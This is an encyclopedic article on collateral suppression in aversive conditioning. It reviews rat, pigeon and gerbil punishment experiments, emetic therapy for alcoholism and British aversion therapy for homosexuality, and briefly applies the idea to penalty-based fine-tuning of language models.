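# Collateral suppression in aversive behavioural conditioning

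## What aversive conditioning is and what counts as collateral suppression

Aversive conditioning pairs a behaviour, or the cues for it, with something unpleasant so that the behaviour becomes rarer. In 1957 a London hospital put Geoffrey Roberts to bed without food for forty-eight hours. Every two hours, day and night, staff injected him with apomorphine, a drug that causes vomiting, and then gave him half a tumbler of neat whisky or gin. Roberts recalled in *The Aversion Treatment* (1960) that he was violently sick within five minutes almost every time.

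The hospital meant to put Roberts off alcohol, so drinking was the target behaviour, which is the behaviour that the person applying the unpleasant event intends to reduce. But the sickness also coincided with the feel of the tumbler, the bed, the ward and the sight of a syringe, and any of these might have become unpleasant to him. Collateral suppression is a fall in behaviour that was not the target, caused by the procedure aimed at the target. If Roberts had afterwards gone off ginger beer or kept away from doctors, that would have been collateral suppression. Whether going off ordinary beer would also count depends on whether the hospital wanted to stop all his drinking or only the spirits. The same is true for patients in Belfast whom doctors made sick with whisky.

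That definition covers only suppression that the conditioning caused. A man who stops drinking after being conditioned with nausea may also leave his darts team because it plays in a pub. He might have left even if he had quit by willpower, so the nausea is a poor explanation of his leaving.

### Two kinds of learning

In classical conditioning, an animal learns that a signal predicts an event. If a tone sounds before each electric shock, a rat soon freezes at the tone alone. While the tone lasts, the rat also stops pressing a lever for food, even though pressing did not cause the shock. Psychologists call this drop in ongoing behaviour conditioned suppression. In punishment, pressing the lever causes the shock, so the rat learns not to press it.

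Punishment in this technical sense need not hurt. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention*, a paper on applied behaviour analysis (the use of learning principles to change behaviour, often with autistic people), gives the example of a driver who parks across two spaces and hears a passer-by call it inconsiderate. If the driver parks that way less often afterwards, the remark was a punisher.

*Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment* (Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally, 2018) distinguishes punishment from avoidance learning by comparing the probability of the unpleasant outcome given the response, p(O|R), with its probability without the response, p(O|no R). If p(O|R) is higher, the arrangement punishes the response. If p(O|no R) is higher, responding makes the outcome less likely and becomes more frequent, which is avoidance learning. If the two are equal, the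 response makes no difference to the outcome, and the animal can learn only from signals in its surroundings.

In the same review, the three researchers hold that punishment specifically reduces the punished response, while fear of a signal reduces reward-seeking of any sort. They also say that punishment suppresses a response more strongly than fear does, but that the response often returns quickly once the punishment stops. Some of the evidence that animals learn different things in the two cases comes from a procedure called blocking. Once a light reliably predicts shock, a rat learns little about a tone added to the light, because the tone adds no information about the shock. Blocking also occurs between two signals that each mark a period when pressing brings shock, but not when one signal predicts shock whatever the animal does and the other marks a period of punishment.

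Outside such experiments, the two kinds of learning usually occur together. If a mouse that has been pressing a lever for food starts getting a shock for each press, it presses less. It may have learned that pressing brings shock, or it may have come to fear the lever itself as a signal for shock. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues argue that the drop in pressing alone is not enough to tell which, and that both kinds of learning contribute in most punishment experiments. Fear tends to be strongest in the early sessions and then fades, because a mouse that has stopped pressing sits near the lever without being shocked.

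Clinical procedures were more mixed still. Roberts's injection would have made him sick whether or not he drank, so by the test of probabilities nobody punished his drinking; the whisky was a signal that came just before nausea. Yet he did drink and then vomit, and he may have learned it as a consequence. Clinicians themselves ran the terms together. Boland, in a thesis on aversion treatment for alcoholism, calls the aversive agent "the UCS or punishing stimulus", as if the names were interchangeable. (UCS stands for unconditioned stimulus, the term in classical conditioning for an event that produces its reaction without prior learning.)

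In British aversion therapy for homosexuality, the same apparatus could be used to teach avoidance or only to pair a picture with pain. The therapist typically showed the patient homoerotic pictures while giving electric shocks or an emetic. *An Inclusive History of LGBTQ+ Aversion Therapy* (Davison, Hubbard and colleagues, 2024) describes versions in which the patient worked the slide projector and could avoid a shock by pressing a button to change the picture. At other times the button did not work, so only the pairing remained, and the wait between picture and shock added to the distress. Shocking a person when they hit or bite themselves is closest to plain punishment, though the therapist and the device can presumably also become signals for shock.

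### Five outcomes that look alike

Once the target behaviour has decreased, several different things may have happened to the person's other behaviour, and a casual observer will confuse them.

Suppression can spread to similar stimuli. Someone who was ill after eating oysters refuses mussels and is wary of prawns, but eats cod as before. The act is eating in each case, and the reluctance weakens as the food becomes less like an oyster. A curve showing this decline is called a generalisation gradient.

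Suppression can also spread to related responses. For example, when parents scold a child for shouting at dinner, the child may also stop singing and asking for the salt. All three acts are ways of making noise, and they occur at the same table with the same parents.

A general loss of activity does not depend on the suppressed behaviours resembling the target behaviour. For example, a manager humiliates an employee for a mistake in a report. From then on, whenever the manager is in the room, the employee says little, makes no jokes and eats no biscuits. Talking, joking and eating do not resemble writing a report. If the employee becomes more active when the manager leaves, this is conditioned suppression, with the manager as the signal.

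Suppression can also be confined to the setting of the treatment. For example, drivers slow down for a speed camera and accelerate once they are past it. This is the opposite failure to collateral suppression, because the effect is narrower than the authorities wanted, but anyone who looks only at the road near the camera will count it as a complete success.

Finally, unpunished behaviour may increase while another behaviour is being punished. Psychologists call this punishment contrast. For example, a boy whose parents fine him for playing games on his phone may watch more television. It is often hard to rule out the simpler explanation that he has time to fill. The increase can also hide a loss, because his total screen time may stay level while he gives up something else he enjoyed.

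### What has to be measured

Researchers need a baseline, an untreated comparison behaviour, a second setting and a follow-up to tell these outcomes apart. An experiment on rats shows why the baseline and the comparison must be used together. In *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection*, Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained 48 rats to press two levers for food. They then paired one lever with shock and a signal that predicted it, and left the other lever unchanged.

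The traditional score in this task is a preference ratio, which is presses on the punished lever divided by presses on both levers. Suppose two rats each pressed both levers 20 times a minute before the shocks began. The first keeps pressing at that rate, while the second drops to 5 presses a minute on each lever. Both score 0.5, so the preference ratio doesn't show that the second rat's pressing fell by three quarters. The suppression ratio does show the drop, because it compares each lever with its own baseline. It is usually the present rate divided by the sum of the present and baseline rates, so 0.5 means no change and 0 means complete suppression. The first rat still scores 0.5 on each lever, but the second scores 5/25, or 0.2.

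The 48 rats fell into two groups. Fifteen pressed the punished lever less than at baseline but did not significantly reduce their pressing on the other lever. The remaining 33 modestly reduced their pressing on both. These 33 feared the warning signal about as much as the fifteen did, and Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues conclude that they had failed to connect the shock with their own behaviour. The average over all 48 rats showed clear suppression of the punished lever, which hid the difference between the groups. When the researchers divided the rats into three groups instead of two, four rats, all female, formed a distinct group. They suppressed both levers indiscriminately at first but later suppressed the punished lever more than any other group, so a single early session would have misrepresented them.

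One comparison behaviour is still too few to separate all five outcomes, since a fall in it might reflect either its likeness to the target or a general loss of activity. It helps to have one comparison that shares the act, one that shares the object and one that shares neither. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues describe experiments of the second design, in which rats can lift or press the same lever and only one of the movements brings shock; any fear of the lever's location should then affect both. In pure form, the outcomes would leave these traces:

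| Outcome | Same act, similar object | Different act, same object | Unrelated act | Target in a second setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread to similar stimuli | falls, more so the closer the likeness | little change | little change | falls |
| Spread to related responses | little change | falls | little change | falls |
| General loss of activity | falls | falls | falls | recovers if the signals for danger are absent |
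| Suppression confined to the treatment setting | no prediction | no prediction | no prediction | returns towards baseline |
| Rise in other behaviour | may rise | may rise | may rise | no prediction |

Real cases will often combine rows.

Animal experiments also bear on the second setting. If rats learn to press for a reward in one box and are then punished for pressing in another, they resume pressing when they return to the first box or enter a third box they have never seen. The result in the third box is stronger evidence that the suppression is tied to the place of punishment, because the original surroundings cannot explain it. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues cite this pattern for rats working for food and for rats working for alcohol. A patient's refusal of whisky on the ward is therefore weak evidence that the patient will refuse it in a pub.

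Follow-up matters because suppression can fade, depending on the strength of the punisher. Mild shocks suppress behaviour partly, and often less over time, while severe shocks suppress it completely and permanently. It also matters who reports the outcome. In 1964 a hospital in Chichester forced aversion therapy on a young woman named Janice because of her relationship with another woman. *Lesbian and bisexual women's experiences of aversion therapy in England* (Spandler and Carr, 2022) quotes her recalling that the effect wore off, and that by then she had "learnt to be crafty" and stopped telling the truth in sessions. If her therapists relied on what she told them, they would have recorded a lasting suppression that did not exist.

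Most clinical records fall well short of this standard. The most common figure in the alcohol literature is the share of patients abstinent after a year. It measures only the target behaviour, so an abstinent patient who had also stopped enjoying coffee or company would simply count as a success.

### Chronology

Doctors have given emetics to drinkers since the 1930s. *An appraisal of chemical aversion (emetic therapy) approaches to alcoholism treatment* (1991) reports that more than 35,000 patients had received the treatment in at least 75 settings worldwide. About 60% of those at the private hospitals were abstinent after a year, but the paper notes that few experimental evaluations existed. *The Neurobiological Mechanism of Chemical Aversion (Emetic) Therapy for Alcohol Use Disorder* describes a ten-day inpatient programme that was still running in the 2010s at Schick Shadel, an American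 hospital.

A few American clinicians tried aversion therapy for homosexuality in the 1920s and 1930s, and larger trials followed in Prague in the 1950s. According to Spandler and Carr, British psychologists then took it up with more enthusiasm than the Prague results warranted. They practised it from the 1950s to the 1980s. The Maudsley Hospital in London trained many of the practitioners, and Crumpsall Hospital in Manchester ran the largest British experiments. Use peaked in the 1960s and 1970s and declined after 1973, when psychiatric organisations began to remove homosexuality from their lists of disorders. In the UK, homosexuality remained a classifiable mental illness until 1992, according to *Nurses and subordination* (Dickinson, Cook and colleagues, 2013). The World Psychiatric Association declared all such treatment unethical in 2016.

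Shock was first used to punish self-injury in the 1960s. *A quantitative examination of punishment research* (Lydon, Healy and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 368 articles from 1967 to 2013 on punishment of every kind, including shock, for challenging behaviour in people with developmental disabilities. Publication peaked in the early 1980s, with fewer than ten articles a year since 1990. The Association for Behavior Analysis holds that shock is never appropriate, although its own task force had suggested keeping shock available for select cases. *Contingent Electric Skin Shock* (Blenkush, O'Neill and O'Neill, 2023) objects to the association's position, but its authors have a conflict of interest because they work at the Judge Rotenberg Center in Massachusetts, which uses shock on its residents.

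Penalty-based fine-tuning is further training of a language model (a program that generates text by assigning probabilities to possible continuations) in which developers lower the probability of outputs they have marked as bad. The same parameters produce every answer, so a penalty on one answer can change the probability of others. Collateral suppression in a model is a fall in the probability of answers that nobody meant to discourage.

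### Whose target

"Collateral" here means outside the clinician's aim, whether or not that aim was justified. As Davison and colleagues point out, British clinicians classed same-sex desire and cross-dressing as "paraphilias", alongside paedophilia and exhibitionism, and thought the same treatment was suitable for all of them. Same-sex desire was harmless, and suppressing it injured gay patients even though it was the intended effect.

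Maureen, a teenager in the early 1960s, received injections and shocks over six weeks while pictures of women appeared on a screen; her mother had signed the consent form against Maureen's will. She told an interviewer that for three months she could not face being anywhere near women, and that the treatment did nothing to make her like men. In the terms defined above, the loss of desire was the target and the inability to be near women was collateral. She had no reason to draw that line. (Her account and Janice's are strikingly alike in wording, which Spandler and Carr put down perhaps to shared experience and a common way of telling such stories, so the two are weaker evidence than two independent reports would be.)

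Clinicians disagreed about these treatments even then. In a survey of British behavioural psychologists in the early 1970s, the great majority said they would rather help homosexual patients to be comfortable with their sexuality, while 13% had tried, or would consider trying, to change a patient who did not want to change. *The response of mental health professionals to clients seeking help* refers to interviews with 30 professionals who had developed and given these treatments. Many had been ambivalent from the start, and over the years they came to see how much social prejudice had shaped the treatments.

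The aim also determined what therapists recorded. A therapist who regarded a woman's attraction to women as the illness had little reason to ask whether she could still sit next to a female colleague, and might have seen her avoidance as progress. A published case report that mentions no side effects is therefore weak evidence that there were none.

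## The view that punishment suppresses behaviour in general

Laboratory psychologists had reason to expect punishment to have side effects even where case reports mentioned none. A rat that gets a shock for pressing a lever may come to fear the lever and the box around it, and a frightened rat stops much of what it was doing. If punishment works this way, punishing one act will reduce many others. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner, best known for his experiments on reward, and his student William Estes developed this account in the 1940s.

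In his textbook *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), Skinner thought that punishment suppresses a response only temporarily, and that this brief effect does not justify the fear and neurotic disturbance it causes. In the long run, he wrote, punishment works "to the disadvantage of both the punished organism and the punishing agency". Solomon quotes this line in *Punishment* (1964) and calls the evidence behind it shabby, though he agrees that a punished animal learns fear.

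### Fear of a signal

Estes and Skinner first demonstrated conditioned suppression in *Some Quantitative Properties of Anxiety* (1941). They trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and then sounded a tone that lasted several minutes and ended with a shock, whether or not the rat pressed. After repeated pairings, the rats pressed much less during the tone.

Researchers usually measure the effect with the suppression ratio, which compares responding during the signal with responding in an equally long baseline period just before it. A rat that presses 40 times before the tone and 10 times during it scores 10/(10 + 40) = 0.20. A score of 0.50 means no change, and a higher score means that the rat sped up. The share of baseline responding that remains is r/(1 − r), where r is the ratio. For this rat, that is 0.20/0.80, or a quarter. A score of 0.33 means that pressing has halved, though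 it can look mild.

In the 1941 design, some shocks must have come just after a press by chance, and a rat might have taken them for punishment. Campese, Gonzaga and colleagues (2015) ruled this out in *Modulation of instrumental responding by a conditioned threat stimulus*. Their rats learned to lick a spout for sugar water in one box. In a second box, which had striped walls and no spout, the rats heard three tones that each ended in a one-second shock. More than two weeks later, back in the first box, the control rats licked less when the tone sounded, although no shock had ever followed a lick or occurred in that box.

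So a signal for shock can suppress behaviour that has no connection with shock. But nobody had punished these rats, and the wide view holds only if punishment also turns its surroundings into signals for shock.

### From the signal to the punished lever

Solomon describes what probably happens when a hungry rat gets a brief, intense shock for pressing a lever. It startles and lets go of the lever within a fifth of a second. Then it freezes for a few seconds, breathes heavily, urinates and defecates. Just before the shock the rat saw the lever, touched it and felt its own paw move, and these sensations now have the same role as the tone. According to Estes, the rest of the box becomes frightening too, though less so. When the rat next encounters these cues, it becomes afraid and stops what it is doing. Pressing is suppressed most because the rat can't press without encountering the most frightening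 cues.

The order of events matters, as we would expect if the animal learns what comes before shock. If an experimenter shocks a cat while it eats from a familiar cup, the cat cries, retreats and is slow to eat there again. After a few repetitions it may starve itself. If the same shock comes first, as a signal that food is ready, the cat may start eating within five seconds. Solomon cites both results, which can occur with the same amounts of food and shock.

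Estes (1967), in *Outline of a Theory of Punishment*, looks back at the experiments that had led him to this account in 1944. In one of them he stopped giving rats food for pressing and shocked every press for forty minutes. He then let them press without food or shock for an hour a day over four days. Pressing that no longer earns food normally declines from day to day, a process called extinction. The punished rats instead recovered after the shocks ended. One group caught up with rats that had never received shocks, and another overtook them. If shock had weakened the habit itself, Estes reasoned, pressing should have gone on falling, so something temporary must have been holding it down. (The group that overtook the controls had received five hours of training with food against the controls' one, so the extra training may explain some of the overshoot.)

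He also gave rats periodic shocks that did not depend on their behaviour. Their pressing fell and recovered over roughly the same course as that of punished rats.

A third experiment separated fear of the box from knowledge about the lever. After ten minutes in which every press brought a shock, one group of rats spent two hours in the box without shocks and with the levers removed, while another group stayed out of it. When both groups could press again, the first recovered much faster, although it had learned nothing new about pressing. Estes concluded that fear of the surroundings accounted for at least a major part of the normal effect of punishment. However, he reports only lever pressing from all three experiments, so the evidence that suppression spread to other behaviour is indirect. If fear of the box suppressed pressing, it should also have suppressed other things the rats did there.

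### Why fear interrupts

By 1967 Estes thought the account was incomplete because nobody had explained why fear stops behaviour. Saying that the animal freezes only describes the effect. He had first thought that fear causes unfamiliar bodily sensations, so the rat no longer feels that it is in the situation where it learned to press. But a strange noise disrupts an animal less each time it occurs, whereas the effect of punishment usually grows with repetition.

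Estes replaced this idea with a competition of motives. To press for food, a rat needs a cue, such as the lever, and support from its hunger. Pain, or the expectation of pain, inhibits that support. In his illustrative calculations, Estes multiplied the probability of the response without punishment by 1 − a, where a is the strength of the animal's expectation of shock, from 0 to 1. Suppose an unpunished rat would run down an alley for food on 60% of trials. If a is 0.75, a punished rat runs on 0.60 × 0.25, or 15%, of trials. After the shocks stop, a decreases and the running recovers.

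A rat that is free to respond or not may recover late, because it can't find out that pressing has become safe until it presses. It also doesn't find out that the food has stopped. When it tries the lever again, it may therefore press more than a rat that has been pressing without getting food all along, which would account for the overshoot.

According to the revised theory, fear should reduce only what an animal does for food, water and other rewards. It should not reduce, and may even increase, what the animal does to get away from danger. Campese and colleagues describe this pattern in rats that run between two compartments. A tone paired with shock slows the rats when they are running to collect food, but makes them run more when they are running to prevent shocks. By the same reasoning, a frightened child would play and eat less but might hide or apologise more.

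### Shock the animal cannot control

If shock follows only lever presses, a rat can learn that doing anything else is safe. If a tone comes before every shock, silence is safe, and Estes expected suppression to become increasingly confined to the tone. But if shocks arrive at unpredictable times, with no warning and whatever the rat does, the rat can associate them only with the box. Many features of the box then become frightening, and none marks a safe period. Shock that does not depend on the response should therefore suppress behaviour more widely than punishment does.

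Such shock need not suppress any one response more deeply. *Stimulus control of punishment effects* (Doughty, Doughty and colleagues, 2007) describes a comparison that Nathan Azrin made with pigeons in 1956. The birds pecked a key for food during two alternating periods, one under an orange light. In one procedure, pecks under the orange light brought shocks at irregular intervals. Pecking under that light soon stopped completely, while pecking in the other period stayed level or rose slightly. In the second procedure, shocks came at irregular times under the orange light whether or not the bird pecked, and they reduced pecking only a little. Estes could reply that a shock straight after a peck conditions fear to the key more strongly. But fear of the orange light should have been present in both procedures, and it seems to explain only a small part of the drop in pecking in the first.

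Braud and Prytula found a similar difference in how long suppression lasted. They shocked rats on the tongue or the paws, either for licking a sugar solution or regardless of licking. Every group licked less for a while, but only the rats shocked on the paws for licking differed from unshocked controls in recovery time.

To find out how broadly punishment suppresses behaviour, researchers have to measure several kinds of behaviour, as they did in work on learned helplessness. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) reviews that work. In Seligman and Maier's original experiment, one dog could end each shock by pressing a panel. A second dog received identical shocks at the same times but could not affect them, and a third received none. Later, all three could escape shock by jumping a low barrier. The first and third dogs learned to do so, but the second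 typically did not.

Later experiments, mostly on rats, showed that inescapable shock also reduced other behaviour. The animals ate and drank less, fought less, had less social contact and slept badly. Equal amounts of escapable shock had none of these effects, so the loss of other behaviour doesn't depend only on the amount of shock. However, rats ran less in a wheel and lost some of their preference for sugar water after either kind of shock. These experiments also don't compare punishment with free shock directly, because the animals that could end a shock had not caused it by their behaviour.

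Seligman and Maier first proposed that the animals became passive because they had learned that their actions made no difference. This did not easily explain why the passivity wore off in two or three days. Baratta and colleagues now argue the opposite, that prolonged shock produces passivity by itself, by strongly activating serotonin-releasing cells in the brainstem. In their account, learning that it can end the shock allows an animal to inhibit this reaction. The revision favours the view that punishment suppresses behaviour in general, at least for long and severe treatment. Behaviour would be broadly suppressed unless the animal learned that it had some control. These experiments provide little evidence about the effects of a single mild punishment.

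### Suppression on days without shock

Solinas, Lardeux and colleagues (2024), in *Delay of punishment highlights differential vulnerability to developing addiction-like behavior*, found that punishment also affected some rats on days without shocks. They trained 48 male rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, and before any shocks the rats pressed about 122 times per session. About once a week, in a session marked by a flashing light, presses also brought shocks, which grew longer as the rat kept pressing. The researchers split each of two batches at its median, classing the 24 rats that tolerated less shock as sensitive and the other 24 as resistant.

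They then compared the ordinary session on the day before the shocks with the one on the day after. The resistant rats pressed as much as before. The sensitive rats pressed less, although the second session had neither shocks nor a flashing light, and they needed several shock-free sessions to return towards their usual rate.

The researchers also varied the delay between a press and its shock from 0 to 12 seconds. Delay made the shock a weaker punisher, and the average number of presses in a shock session rose from about 22 with no delay to about 51 at 12 seconds. But among the sensitive rats, the drop on the following day was about the same at every delay. This fits fear of the box, since a shock that comes 12 seconds late is harder to connect with the press but still happens in the same place. The contrast is less sharp than the averages suggest, because the sensitive rats hardly responded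 to delay in the shock sessions either, and tolerated more shock only when it came 12 seconds late.

Presses on the same lever fell on the safe days, so the experiment shows suppression spreading to another occasion rather than to another act. The evidence on other behaviour is mixed. Sensitive rats spent less time in the middle of an open arena, which researchers take as a sign of anxiety, but Solinas and colleagues tested this only at the end, so they can't tell whether the anxiety came before the shocks or resulted from them. In the early weeks they also ran sessions in which each pellet required more presses than the last. The two groups worked about equally hard in those sessions, which counts against a general loss of appetite.

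### People as signals

Murray Sidman, an American behaviour analyst, extended the argument to parents, teachers and governments in *Coercion and Its Fallout* (1989). If fear attaches to whatever comes before punishment, it will also attach to the person who punishes. In a passage that Doughty and colleagues quote, Sidman wrote that "anyone who uses shock becomes a shock". A child might then stop the punished behaviour but also avoid a strict father altogether, and so lose his help and company. Sidman's definition of coercion covered negative reinforcement as well as punishment, so it included getting people to act by letting them escape something unpleasant. Rocha and Hunziker, in *A critical assessment of Murray Sidman's approach to coercion*, regard this definition as problematic.

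Doughty and colleagues doubted that the process was automatic and reviewed 67 experiments in which punishment occurred in one situation but not in another. They looked for animals or people that slowed down as soon as the signal for punishment appeared, before any punisher arrived. Only five experiments showed this beyond doubt, none of them with people. In seven others the subjects slowed down only after the first punisher, and the remaining 55 were ambiguous.

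These numbers weaken Sidman's case less than they seem to. Twenty-two of the experiments were ambiguous only because they lacked a comparison with response-independent shock, so fear of the signal alone might have explained the result. Even if it did, Sidman's point that a punishing father is frightening would still hold.

One of the experiments in the review is harder for him to explain. In 1975 Weisman shocked pigeons for every peck at a key that showed a white line. He then tested them with the line but no shocks. They pecked slowly at first and then at a high rate for the rest of the tests. The birds had been responding to the shocks themselves, and the line had little lasting effect on their pecking.

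### What recovery proves

The view that punishment suppresses behaviour in general owes much of its influence to Estes's finding that punished rats eventually resume responding. Skinner and others took this to mean that punishment never weakens a habit and only produces fear that suppresses it for a time. Solomon objected that the result depended on how the experimenters had punished the animals. Skinner's 1938 experiment had used only a slap on the paw from the lever, not the severe shocks that suppress a response permanently. Most of the experiments that found only temporary suppression had also given the animal no other way to get food.

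Azrin and a colleague, William Holz, proposed a different explanation in 1966. In Estes's experiment the shocks began when the food stopped. The rats could have treated shock as a sign that no food was coming, and started pressing again when the sign disappeared. Shahan, Sutton and colleagues (2023), in *Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment*, tested this with three groups of rats, which could earn food only in the first of four phases:

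| Group | Phase 1, food | Phase 2, no food | Phase 3, no food | Phase 4, no food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | shock | shock | no shock | no shock |
| Second | shock | no shock | shock | no shock |
| Third | no shock | shock | no shock | no shock |

The third group repeated Estes's arrangement, in which shock started just as food stopped. The other two groups had already received food and shock together, so shock did not signal to them that food had stopped. Shahan and colleagues found some evidence for Azrin and Holz's explanation in the third group. All the other changes in pressing appeared to result from adding or removing something unpleasant.

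Shahan and colleagues accept that the effects of punishment may often be temporary, but they deny that this makes punishment a weaker or less direct process than reward. Rats also stop pressing some time after the food stops, and few people would conclude from this that the food never worked. The old argument assumed that reward strengthens a habit directly, which they consider false. Estes had reached much the same position by 1967, when he wrote that he had been right to look for a symmetry between reward and punishment but had looked for the wrong kind.

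Recovery alone is therefore weak evidence of how widely punishment suppresses behaviour. A rat that starts pressing again when the shocks stop may have lost its fear of the box, or it may have learned that presses brought shocks and then noticed that they no longer do. The second explanation fits Estes's experiment with the missing levers less well, because the rats recovered faster after two hours in which they could not press at all.

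## The view that punishment suppresses only what is punished

Estes recorded only lever pressing, so he could not tell whether his frightened rats also groomed or drank less. When other psychologists recorded a second behaviour alongside the punished one, some found that it stayed the same or even increased. These results are hard to explain if punishment works mainly by making an animal afraid of its surroundings.

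Azrin and Holz set out this view in their 1966 chapter on punishment. They treated punishment as the reverse of reward. Food makes an animal press a lever more often because the food depends on the press, and shock makes it press less often for the same reason. To eliminate a response, they advised delivering the punisher immediately, at full strength from the start and if possible after every response, while giving the animal another way to get its food. The punished response should then become less frequent while the animal remains free to do everything else.

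The advice to punish immediately and strongly should also help to keep the effect narrow. An immediate shock leaves the rat no time to do anything else that the shock might also punish. If the shock comes ten seconds late, the rat may be sniffing the wall or drinking. A rat that tolerates weak shocks may receive hundreds of them, which gives it many more chances to learn to fear the box than a rat that gives up after three strong ones.

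### Pecking more where it is safe

In 1962, Brethower and Reynolds found that punishing an act in one condition could increase the same act in another. Their pigeons pecked for food in two alternating conditions, and in one of them pecking also brought shocks. The birds pecked less in that condition and more in the safe one. If they had simply become afraid of the box or the key, they should have pecked less in both.

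The increase, called punishment contrast, might have come from lost food rather than from shock. In these experiments, food usually becomes available at irregular intervals, and the next peck collects it. If the average interval is 30 seconds, a pigeon that pecks about once a second gets food roughly every 31 seconds, and one that pecks every ten seconds gets it every 40. But a pigeon so deterred that it pecks only once a minute gets food every 90 seconds, about a third as often as the first. Pigeons tend to peck faster in one condition when an experimenter makes food scarcer in the other, even without shock.

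Crosbie, Williams and colleagues (1997), in *Schedule Interactions Involving Punishment with Pigeons and Humans*, removed this problem by holding the rate of reward constant. In 20 conditions across three experiments, they punished responding in one period and measured unpunished responding in another. The punisher was either electric shock or response cost, the loss of something already earned. Some conditions had a different signal for each period, while others had no signals to distinguish the periods. The researchers also varied whether a blackout separated the periods.

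Unpunished responding fell in 12 of the 20 conditions, though less consistently in three of them. It rose in four and did not change in the other four. So contrast does occur, and lost food can't be the whole explanation, but falls were three times as common as rises.

The increases occurred consistently only when the two periods had different signals and the subjects were being punished with shock for the first time, and they shrank as the punishment went on. Falls and cases of no change occurred with every combination of the variables that Crosbie and colleagues studied. No existing theory of contrast could explain the whole pattern.

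These results are hard to explain on the narrow view. Unpunished responding fell even in conditions where a signal marked the safe period. It also fell in conditions without signals, but defenders of the view can fairly set those aside, because a pigeon that cannot tell when pecking is dangerous has good reason to peck less throughout. Their best remaining defence is that the subjects were making much the same response in both periods, so the experiments test the view where it is most likely to fail and don't show that a pigeon shocked for pecking also preens less.

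### Two levers in one box

Giving a rat two levers makes the responses easier to tell apart. In an experiment in *Instrumental aversion coding in the basolateral amygdala*, eight rats could press one lever at a time, with the available lever alternating every five minutes. They pressed both equally before the punishment began. Then every tenth press on one lever brought a 0.4-milliampere shock, while both levers still produced food. Over six sessions, presses on the punished lever dropped and later rose slightly, while presses on the safe lever increased from session to session.

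That increase looks like contrast, but it could be a recovery. If the first shocks made the rats wary of both levers, and they then learned that one was safe, presses on the safe lever would rise across sessions without exceeding their original level. The wide view predicts the early dip and the narrow view predicts the recovery, so an increase across sessions is not enough to show which view is right.

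The rats in *Disinhibition of ventral tegmental area during initial punishment learning* also got a shock for every tenth press on one lever. The researchers then presented both levers together without shocks, and the rats strongly preferred the lever that had been safe. This evidence is clearer in one respect, because fear of the box cannot explain a preference between two levers in the same box. The rats might still have feared the sight of the punished lever, and a preference for the safe lever does not rule out less pressing overall.

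*Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning* describes a version of the task for people, in which participants earned points with two responses. One response also produced a warning signal, followed by a loss of points unless the participant activated a shield, which was only sometimes available. Participants increasingly preferred the safe response as the task went on. Those who kept making the punished response had failed to learn that it caused the losses, much like most of the 48 rats described earlier. The narrow effect therefore seems to require the learner to work out which response brings the punisher.

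### Recording everything the animal does

Adding a second lever lets researchers measure only one alternative to the punished response. Dunham (1971), in *Punishment: Method and Theory*, complained that researchers usually lumped together everything an animal did besides the response they were measuring. He wanted them to record several activities, then punish one and see what happened to each.

His first evidence came by accident. Pigeons pecking at a key for food sometimes missed and hit the wall beside it. When he and his colleagues punished pecks at the key, the birds hit the wall more often. Later he gave two rats food for pressing a lever on a schedule that makes rats drink far more than they need. One rat got mild shocks for pressing and the other for drinking. In both rats, the punished behaviour fell at once, while the unpunished one was disrupted for a while and then rose above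 its earlier level. When he later swapped the punished behaviours, the results were similar, except that the rat first shocked for drinking did not consistently drink more than its baseline.

The fullest test used nine gerbils. For half an hour a day, each gerbil had food, water and a strip of adding-machine paper, which gerbils like to shred. Eating, drinking and shredding filled about 25 of the 30 minutes. An observer behind one-way glass timed each activity. Then the experimenter punished a different activity in each group of three gerbils. A gerbil received a 0.2-milliampere shock as soon as it began the punished activity and another every two seconds until it stopped. The shocks made the animals attack the metal bars of the floor, so the observer began to time that as well.

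| Punished activity | Activity that rose above its baseline |
|---|---|
| Eating | Shredding paper, in all three gerbils |
| Shredding paper | Biting the floor bars, in all three gerbils |
| Drinking | Shredding paper in two gerbils, biting the bars in one |

In every gerbil, exactly one alternative activity rose above its baseline. The need to fill the time once spent eating does not explain why only one activity grew. Suppose an animal spends 60% of the session shredding, 30% eating and 10% drinking. If it stopped eating and divided the free time in proportion to its other habits, shredding would rise to about 86% and drinking to about 14%, both more than 40% above their old levels. A general state of excitement should also have increased several activities.

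Dunham instead suggested two rules: the activity that most often or most quickly brings shock will fall and stay low, and the activity that best predicts freedom from shock will rise. When eating brings shock, a gerbil is safe while it shreds, and because it shreds a lot, it has many chances to learn this. Biting the bars is also a good predictor of safety, because it comes straight after a shock, when the gerbil has stopped eating. The rules did not settle which of the two a gerbil would do more. Some gerbils bit the bars more at first but ended up shredding more.

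The timing also counts against many older theories, which held that an animal stops the punished act because some other behaviour crowds it out. The punished activity fell quickly, but its replacement grew slowly after an initial disruption, so the replacement could hardly have caused the fall.

Dunham also cited the gerbil results against Estes's revised theory, which implies that a gerbil shocked for eating should also drink less. The gerbils shocked for eating drank their usual amount. However, they had a strong reason to keep drinking, because they could get water only during the half-hour sessions, whereas the experimenter made up any missed food an hour later. The shocks were also mild and ended when the gerbil stopped eating. Stronger shocks, or a less urgent activity than drinking, would have made a harder test.

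### When one behaviour follows another

In 1982 Dunham and colleagues again recorded a whole repertoire of behaviour. As before, the most likely alternative to the punished behaviour increased, but the behaviour that usually followed the punished one decreased, even though it had never been punished.

A behaviour that often follows the punished one can become less frequent without fear, because it has fewer occasions to occur. Suppose a gerbil has 30 bouts of eating in a session, washes its face after half of them, and washes five more times for other reasons, making 20 washes in all. If punishment cuts its eating to six bouts and it still washes after half of them, it washes 3 + 5 = 8 times, a fall of 60%. In general, if T is the number of bouts of the target behaviour, p the share of them that the second behaviour follows, and g the number of times the second behaviour occurs independently,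 the second behaviour occurs pT + g times. When T falls, this total falls even if p and g stay the same.

Such links have many ordinary causes. Dry food leaves crumbs and makes an animal thirsty, and a trip to the food bin may take it past the water. Once the animal stops eating there, it may no longer get crumbs on its face or pass the water.

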